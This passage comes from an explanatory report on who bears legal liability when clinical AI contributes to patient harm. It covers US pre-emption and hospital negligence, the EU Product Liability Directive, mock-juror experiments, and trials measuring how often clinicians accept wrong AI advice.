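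The label can still save a developer money. In many states jurors divide fault into percentages, and some or all defendants pay only their own share. If a jury awarded $1 million and put 80 per cent of the fault on the radiologist, the developer might owe $200,000. The patient could lose part of the award if the radiologist's insurance did not cover the other $800,000.

### When FDA review blocks a claim

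Federal law sometimes overrides state law, which is called pre-emption. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them, and the Supreme Court has held that a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. The effect depends on how the device reached the market:

| Route to market | What the FDA decides | Effect on a patient's claim |
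|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Blocks most claims, except those based on a breach of the FDA's own requirements |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Usually does not block claims |
| De novo classification, for new types of lower-risk device | General or special controls are enough to make this type of device reasonably safe and effective | Unsettled |
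| No review, as for non-device software | Nothing | No device approval that could block a claim |

The Supreme Court established the first two rules in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). It treated the routes differently because premarket approval examines a particular device's safety, while a 510(k) review mainly compares the device with an older one. The great majority of AI devices were cleared through 510(k), so pre-emption rarely protects their developers.

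Juries may not hear that a device was cleared, because some judges exclude that evidence. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisson v. C. R. Bard*, the Fourth Circuit in 2016 upheld the exclusion of 510(k) clearance evidence from a case about a device's design because it would be more prejudicial than informative. The Chamber had argued for the opposite result.

The "clinician decides" label does not help developers argue pre-emption and may even deprive them of that defence. If a patient sues over software that qualifies for the Cures Act exemption, the developer has no federal approval to rely on. This makes little difference for most products, because they would otherwise have needed only 510(k) clearance, which gives little support for pre-emption. It matters more for a product that would have needed premarket approval.

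### The hospital's own negligence

Suing the hospital is often simpler than suing the developer, because the law is older and the patient doesn't have to prove that software is a product. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a salaried radiologist negligently accepts the software's advice, the patient can sue the hospital for the radiologist's mistake. Many US physicians are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for a contractor's negligence if it led the patient to believe that the contractor was on its staff.

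Vicarious liability depends on a person's negligence. A model is not an employee, so if its advice was wrong but every clinician acted reasonably, the hospital is not vicariously liable. The patient would then have to show that the hospital itself was negligent.

Many states allow patients to sue a hospital for its own negligence, a claim known as corporate negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee the people who practise medicine there, and adopt adequate rules for patient care. Courts have rarely applied these duties to AI, but they plausibly could. The cardiologist in the Sampson case criticised the clinic on similar grounds when he said it should not have used a programme meant for people in their fifties on a man of 29.

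The Epic Sepsis Model shows what a hospital might have to check. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, built the model into its records system to warn staff when an inpatient might be developing sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 stays at their hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

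The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

A hospital could have breached its duty at several points with a model like this:

- Selection: it could have relied on the supplier's figures without asking which patients they came from.
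- Validation: it could have switched on the alerts without first running the model silently on its own records and comparing the results with actual cases.
- Monitoring: it could have failed to count missed cases and false alarms afterwards, or ignored the results.

Bettelheim reported that hospitals generally want developers to monitor these systems, because flaws in "black box" models are hard to identify. That is a good reason to make developers explain and correct a fault, but the Michigan researchers found the poor performance without seeing inside the model, using only its scores and the patients' records. Every hospital that uses such a model has both, though a small hospital may lack the statisticians to analyze them.

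A patient would still have trouble proving that the hospital's failure caused the injury. If the model missed her sepsis, the hospital could argue that the model was only an extra safeguard and that she was no worse off than in a hospital without it. That defence fails if nurses checked patients less often because they relied on the alerts. The patient might also argue that staff had learned to ignore real alarms because so many others were false.

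*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who must choose, validate, monitor and correct a clinical AI system. Agyei does not mean that no law applies, and recommends a list of responsibilities without claiming that they are existing duties. Until courts rule on the issue, a hospital's lawyer can argue that no settled standard required the hospital to test the model.

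Joint Commission guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care may weaken that argument. The Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a body to govern AI, ask suppliers how they tested a tool and for which patients, check for bias, monitor performance after installation, train staff and report safety problems confidentially.

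A patient's lawyer could use the Joint Commission's guidance to show what a hospital should have done, even though the guidance is voluntary and a hospital does not lose its accreditation by ignoring it. In *Lowe*, the court let the experts use usability standards that were not legal requirements to show what Cerner should have done. The argument against a hospital would be stronger once most hospitals follow the guidance.

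### Contracts that shift the cost

The hospital and the developer may already have agreed who will pay. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Contracts can also cap what a developer owes the hospital, or disclaim any promise that the output is accurate. Colton advised developers of health care software to include indemnities in their contracts with customers, drafted "to provide for broadest protection possible". Colton also advised them on clear warnings and liability insurance, and recommended leaving out "approve all" buttons where possible.

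Suppose a jury holds a developer and a hospital equally responsible for a $2 million injury. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the whole amount. The patient receives the same sum as long as the hospital can pay, but the developer has less reason to fix the fault. A large health system may be able to negotiate a contract in which the developer indemnifies it instead.

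An indemnity does not normally take away the patient's right to sue, because the patient never signed it. But a contract can still affect that right. In *Sampson*, the court used the clause on final decisions, which was not an indemnity, to work out what HeartWise was responsible for, and so what Sampson's widow could blame it for. Developers therefore have good reason to write the "clinician decides" label into their licences as well as their marketing. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would restrict some terms of this kind, in a separate title on "unconscionable" limits on liability.

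### The European Union's new directive

Patients in the European Union will soon face fewer of these obstacles. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still govern earlier products, but a later update that substantially modifies a model can bring it under the new ones.

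The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. DataGuidance's *EU* noted that the directive's recitals, the explanatory statements before the articles, treat an AI developer as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Information alone is still not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The directive expressly covers the software that produces a language model's advice, so developers would seem to have a weak argument if they compared that advice to the column.

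A patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. For the mammogram software, that evidence could include validation results and records of earlier complaints.

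Courts must also presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them. They presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that the patient suffered;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

If the patient has proved a defect and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, courts presume that the defect caused the injury. Courts also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the patient shows that it is likely.

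These rules would matter most in a case like the missed tumour. An American patient might have to find a safer version of the model and run her scan through it. A European patient might succeed by showing that the software missed far more tumours in patients like her than its developer had claimed, and that earlier detection would probably have helped. Much will depend on how national judges interpret "excessively difficult" and "likely".

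The directive also weakens the argument that the clinician's decision broke the chain of causation. A developer's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. If defective software and a careless radiologist both caused the harm, the patient can recover full compensation from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or hospital under national law. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

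The "clinician decides" label can still help the developer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its intended use and users. A developer can argue that the public should expect less of software that advises radiologists than of software that works alone. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

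The directive does little for a patient who claims that the hospital chose the wrong model or failed to monitor it. A hospital is not a manufacturer unless, for example, it substantially modifies the software, so the patient usually has to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A patient who sues a hospital or clinician over AI therefore still depends on rules that differ between member states.

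## How do jurors assign blame when AI was involved?

When a malpractice claim goes to trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the clinician's care was reasonable. Few juries have heard cases about medical AI, so researchers use hypothetical cases instead. They ask members of the public to read about a patient's injury, vary what the AI advised and what the clinician did, and compare the readers' judgments.

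Price and colleagues concluded that physicians are legally safest when they give standard care, whatever the software recommends. In the experiments, lay people also considered whether the physician followed the software, and they judged clinicians harshly for overruling software that turned out to be right.

### Accepting or rejecting a chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the first of these experiments in March 2020 and published it as *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed 1,356 responses; most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg).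 The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and analysed responses from 1,202 US adults. The four versions correspond to the four scenarios in which Price and colleagues' patient is injured, so their legal predictions can go alongside the ratings:

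| AI recommends | Physician | Liable under the traditional rule? | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | No | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, participants rated the physician who followed non-standard advice slightly higher than the one who rejected it and gave standard care. By 2023, there was no significant difference between the two. If participants had considered only standard care, they would have rated the two physicians who gave the standard dose highest. Contrary to the traditional rule, rejecting non-standard advice did not protect the physician in either year.

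The physician who rejected standard advice received the worst ratings in both years. This physician had both ignored the software and departed from standard care. But the gap between the best and worst ratings fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, so the effect is probably smaller today than in the original experiment.

Participants gave a similar pattern of answers when Tobia and colleagues asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision. This suggests that lay people's idea of customary care depends partly on what the AI advised, which matters in states where custom still sets the standard of care.

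Someone who chooses 4 out of 7 on a rating scale might vote for either side as a juror. Experiments involving radiologists have more closely matched the decision a jury makes.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published two experiments in *NEJM AI*. In one, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, 682 people read about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the family).

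Two versions included an error rate for the AI. The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "clear" results that are wrong, which the researchers put at 1 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of its alerts that are wrong, which they put at 50 per cent. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version:

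| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 13 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this the "AI penalty".

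Participants were clearly more likely to blame a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that proved right, but agreeing with an AI that also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist little protection unless participants learned how rarely the AI missed things. Without that information, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff fell by 6 points for the bleed, which could easily be chance, and by less than 2 for the cancer. In the chemotherapy experiment, by contrast, the physician who followed advice that was standard but wrong was rated best of all.

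Both radiology cases concerned a missed finding, so the results do not show whether jurors would forgive a radiologist who accepts an AI's false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy.

### Why error rates change the result

Bernstein says the penalty arises because people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If the AI found the bleed, they may assume that any careful radiologist would have seen it. Learning that half of its alerts are false makes it easier to see why a radiologist might dismiss one. In the brain-bleed case, this information eliminated the penalty.

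The 1 per cent figure probably had a different effect, because if a model that hardly ever misses anything missed this bleed, the bleed was presumably hard to see. Only about a third of participants sided with the patient in this version, the most favourable to the radiologist.

The effects were weaker in the cancer case. Telling participants about false alarms reduced the plaintiff's share by less than 6 points. With fewer than 140 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two diseases and their outcomes differed in severity, but did not test this.

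A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear these figures, but a false discovery rate of 50 per cent can also support the patient's case. It means half of the flagged scans do show a bleed, which is a strong reason to look carefully before dismissing a flag.

The lawyers could also argue about which rate of false alerts to use, because it depends on how common bleeds are among the hospital's patients. Suppose a model detects 95 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clear scans. If 5 in every 100 scans show a bleed, half of its alerts are false. If only 1 in 100 does, about 84 per cent of the same model's alerts are false. A hospital that has measured the model's performance on its own scans would have much better evidence than one that relies on the developer's brochure.

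### Reading the scan before and after the AI

How a radiologist uses the software also affects blame. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published another experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, they gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. The patient had signs of a stroke, and the radiologist had to rule out bleeding before another physician gave a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse.

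AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged two versions of a case in which a radiologist found no bleed on a scan that AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag, finding no bleed either time, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) sided with the patient.

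The first figure is very close to the 72.9 per cent in the earlier experiment, which makes the AI penalty more credible, at least for this case. The second is close to the earlier result without AI. Reading the scan twice may therefore cancel the penalty, but the new experiment had no group without AI for comparison.

The researchers did not investigate why the second reading helped. Jurors may reward the extra effort, or they may value an opinion that the radiologist formed before seeing the AI's answer. They may also think a bleed must be hard to see if a radiologist missed it twice. If jurors mainly value the second look, a hospital could have radiologists take one only when they disagree with a flag, but if jurors value the independent first opinion, radiologists would have to read every scan before seeing the AI's result.

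The experiment also did not test whether a double reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too. Whether double reading helps radiologists catch more bleeds is a separate, clinical question.

### How blame could lead to more testing

A radiologist who thinks a software flag is a false alarm can dismiss it or order another test. Suppose the software flags 100 scans that the radiologist believes are clear, and the radiologist is right about 98. Dismissing every flag would miss disease in two patients, and their records would show that the software had found it. Ordering more tests for all 100 might find both cases, but 98 people would have an unnecessary test.

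Some of those tests would be worthwhile, since finding two brain bleeds could justify 98 extra scans. A test is defensive when the radiologist orders it only because of the legal risk. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird told Penn State. Defensive follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise the cost of health care for everyone. In the stroke case, another scan could also delay a drug that works better the sooner a patient receives it.

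*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) covered the same experiments and Bernstein's concern about defensive medicine, but described no new trial. Because the experiments measured lay people's opinions of radiologists rather than how many tests radiologists order, defensive testing is still a prediction.

*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overriding it, and confident that liability would be no more of an issue than before. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray. But these were only a few radiologists, and juries do not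 normally decide negligence claims in Britain, so American radiologists might react differently.

### Blame for everyone else

Participants in the radiology experiments were asked only about the radiologist, so they could not hold the developer or the hospital partly responsible. When other researchers offer that choice, people still tend to blame clinicians. Bettelheim cites a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article in which Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

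Some people blame the software itself, which a court cannot do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes by recruiting 199 US adults online and asking each to judge two of four cases involving generative AI: a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants divided fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that provided it and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks for this analysis, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

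The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 responses where participants had blamed the AI, they reassigned at least part of its share to the user, the victim or both.

Some of that was arithmetic, since the remaining shares must still total 100 per cent when one party is removed. But in 26 responses the user or victim gained more than a proportional share. One participant had assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell even though the 15 per cent assigned to its own product had to be redistributed.

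In a hospital, the user is the clinician, so a juror who first blames the mammogram software might end up assigning more of the fault to the radiologist. In states that divide damages by fault, that would reduce what the developer pays. This is only a possibility, because none of the four cases involved a clinician. In the weight-loss case, the closest to medicine, fewer than 10 per cent of responses blamed the AI at all.

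### From a survey to a verdict

The participants in these experiments, often called "mock juries" in news reports, answered individually after reading a short description. A real jury hears days of evidence and then deliberates. Tobia and colleagues noted that each side would normally call an expert, one favouring the AI's advice and the other opposing it. A persuasive radiologist who testified that the bleed was almost invisible might influence jurors more than anything the software did.

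Deliberation could also increase the AI penalty. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment, at least seven would initially favour the patient in about 56 per cent of juries with no AI, and in about 92 per cent when the AI had found the bleed. If juries tended to adopt their initial majority's view, a 17-point gap in individual views would become a 36-point gap in verdicts. Jurors might also talk one another out of the idea that AI is always right.

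Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. If they think an AI flag raises a patient's chance of winning $1 million from 40 to 55 per cent, the claim is worth $150,000 more on average. The experiments could therefore affect settlements even if no jury hears about them.

Studies of jurors are less relevant in countries without civil juries. In Germany, judges decide malpractice claims and rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also gave the chemotherapy case to German physicians, asked them to act as the medical expert, and analysed 248 responses. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice at about 6 out of 7 whether the dose was standard or not. They rated rejecting non-standard advice at 5.79 and rejecting standard advice at 5.31.

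According to the study, German physicians, like American lay people, consider both standard care and the AI's advice. The evidence that they consider standard care is weak, because they rated accepting standard advice and accepting unusual advice almost equally, and the sample was small. The physicians also came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of judging malpractice than court-appointed experts. Still, they were more lenient overall than lay people in either country, so a German expert might judge a doctor who followed a model's unusual advice less harshly than an American jury would.

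## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Jurors tend to blame a radiologist who overrules software that turns out to be right, but following incorrect software can hurt a patient just as badly. In trials published in 2026, clinicians accepted from about a tenth to more than half of a model's wrong answers, although the researchers did not all count acceptance in the same way.

### How researchers measure automation bias

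Real errors are rare and unpredictable, so researchers usually insert their own. They choose cases whose correct answers they know, give clinicians wrong advice on some of them, and compare the clinicians' accuracy with a baseline.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the baseline. Suppose clinicians are right 80 per cent of the time without advice, 88 per cent with correct advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points compared with no advice, but by 58 compared with correct advice, because the larger figure includes the 8 points that correct advice would have added.

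Researchers can also have each clinician answer twice, before and after seeing the advice, and count the correct answers that become wrong. This comes closest to what people usually mean by being misled. But clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than those who see the advice from the start.

Some researchers count every answer that matches the wrong advice as acceptance, as in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents. This overstates acceptance if the clinician would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to check for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a diagnostic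 assistant displayed suggestions during 140 of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent).

The assistant also ran during the other 120 consultations, where the doctors could not see it. Their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40 per cent). Only the difference of about 17 points could be automation bias, and with so few cases even that could be chance. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.)

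The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on which answers are counted as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants judged 50 medical images with AI help. Scored against the original labels, their over-reliance rate was 15.6 per cent. Leaving out the 23 ambiguous images reduced the rate to 11.4 per cent for the same set of responses.

### Trials with language models

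*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references or both. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

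Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. The group with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

Those averages probably understate the effect of an error on a physician who read it, because only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model.

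The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show how many of the flawed cases physicians would have solved alone. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that training failed to prevent the effect here but may still have reduced it.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Physicians were evidently still accepting some errors, but the trial cannot show how many because everyone in it received flawed advice.

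Both trials used planted errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the errors were the model's own. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from the guidelines or textbook it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

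Physicians who had started with the right answer received wrong advice from the model 48 times, and they abandoned the right answer in 17 of those cases, or about 35 per cent. They abandoned another six right answers when the model was not wrong, so those changes need a different explanation. Across all 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 per cent before the advice to 82.6 per cent after it.

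Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have read the passages more generously. Even so, the result raises a problem for the Cures Act exemption, which favours software that shows its sources. These physicians had to assess each source before deciding, yet a passage about the right disease or drug was sometimes enough to make a wrong answer look well founded.

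### The earlier imaging experiments

Much of the earlier evidence came from radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

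| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared their accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with correct advice, so the drop is larger than it would be compared with reading alone. Some of the wrong ratings might have made no difference to the patient, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same care.

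In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions helps clinicians. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Every clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the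 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The average loss from one case with the biased model, when it gave no explanations, was as large as the average gain from about four cases with the standard model. Explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

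The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and they should have revealed its bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted signs of low bone density. Bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, but clinicians shown heatmaps like this still did much worse than they had without AI. So a clinician can have access to the basis of a recommendation, as independent review requires, and not recognise that the basis is irrelevant.

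Physicians may not be more likely to accept wrong advice from software than from people, however. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice that humans had written and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whatever the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A hospital that replaced the software with a second radiologist would still have to worry about deference, although a faulty model can make the same mistake on every similar scan and two radiologists may not.

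### Experience, workload and confidence

Experience protects clinicians from wrong advice in most of these experiments, though rarely completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. These false alarms reduced the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63 per cent. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. Its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people, was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience.

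Novices may be less able than experts to compare AI advice with an independent judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that non-specialists also agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A hospital that buys AI to make up for a shortage of specialists is therefore likely to give it to the staff least able to catch its errors.

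Experience may also stop protecting clinicians if they lose practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

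The evidence on workload is weaker, even though time pressure is the only cause of automation bias that the FDA's 2026 guidance still names. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their attention is stretched. An editorial on the Jabbour experiment, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predicted that time pressure would make such errors worse. But few of the medical experiments put clinicians under much pressure; the Pakistani physicians, for example, had more than 12 minutes per case. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant seemed to help less when doctors had recently seen more simulated patients, but that result could be due to chance.

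A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will accept wrong advice. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less sure of their own ratings than their senior colleagues were, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, which may partly explain why they deferred to the AI. But AI can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were somewhat more confident with AI support, but their confidence was unrelated to whether the AI was right. They diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong.

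People can accept wrong advice even when they distrust it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and so risked the opposite error, disregarding good advice.

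### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Studies that plant errors give clinicians wrong advice much more often than a good product would. The advice was wrong in half the cases shown to the Pakistani physicians who received errors, and in 30 per cent of the mammography test cases. By contrast, the dermatology model was wrong in about 12 per cent of decisions (calculated from the published counts). In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent.

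The total harm is greater when the AI is wrong more often. Very experienced radiologists were 36.8 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. In 1,000 mammograms, that would mean about 110 extra wrong ratings if 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, and about 7 if 2 per cent were.

This calculation assumes that rare errors would mislead radiologists as easily as common ones, which nobody has established. Clinicians who see an error in every third case may become suspicious, so a trial with many errors could underestimate how readily they accept one from software that is nearly always right. On the other hand, errors that researchers design to be clinically significant may be more convincing than the average real one. Real errors also tend to occur in different cases from planted ones. If a model fails mostly on hard cases, clinicians often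 struggle with those cases too, as the hidden suggestions in the Spanish experiment showed.

In the pathology trial, pathologists adopted the model's error and became less accurate as a result in 12 observations. This was 0.2 per cent of all observations and 10 per cent of those in which the model was wrong. Both rates are low, but only the second measures how well pathologists catch the model's errors, and a developer could truthfully advertise the first.

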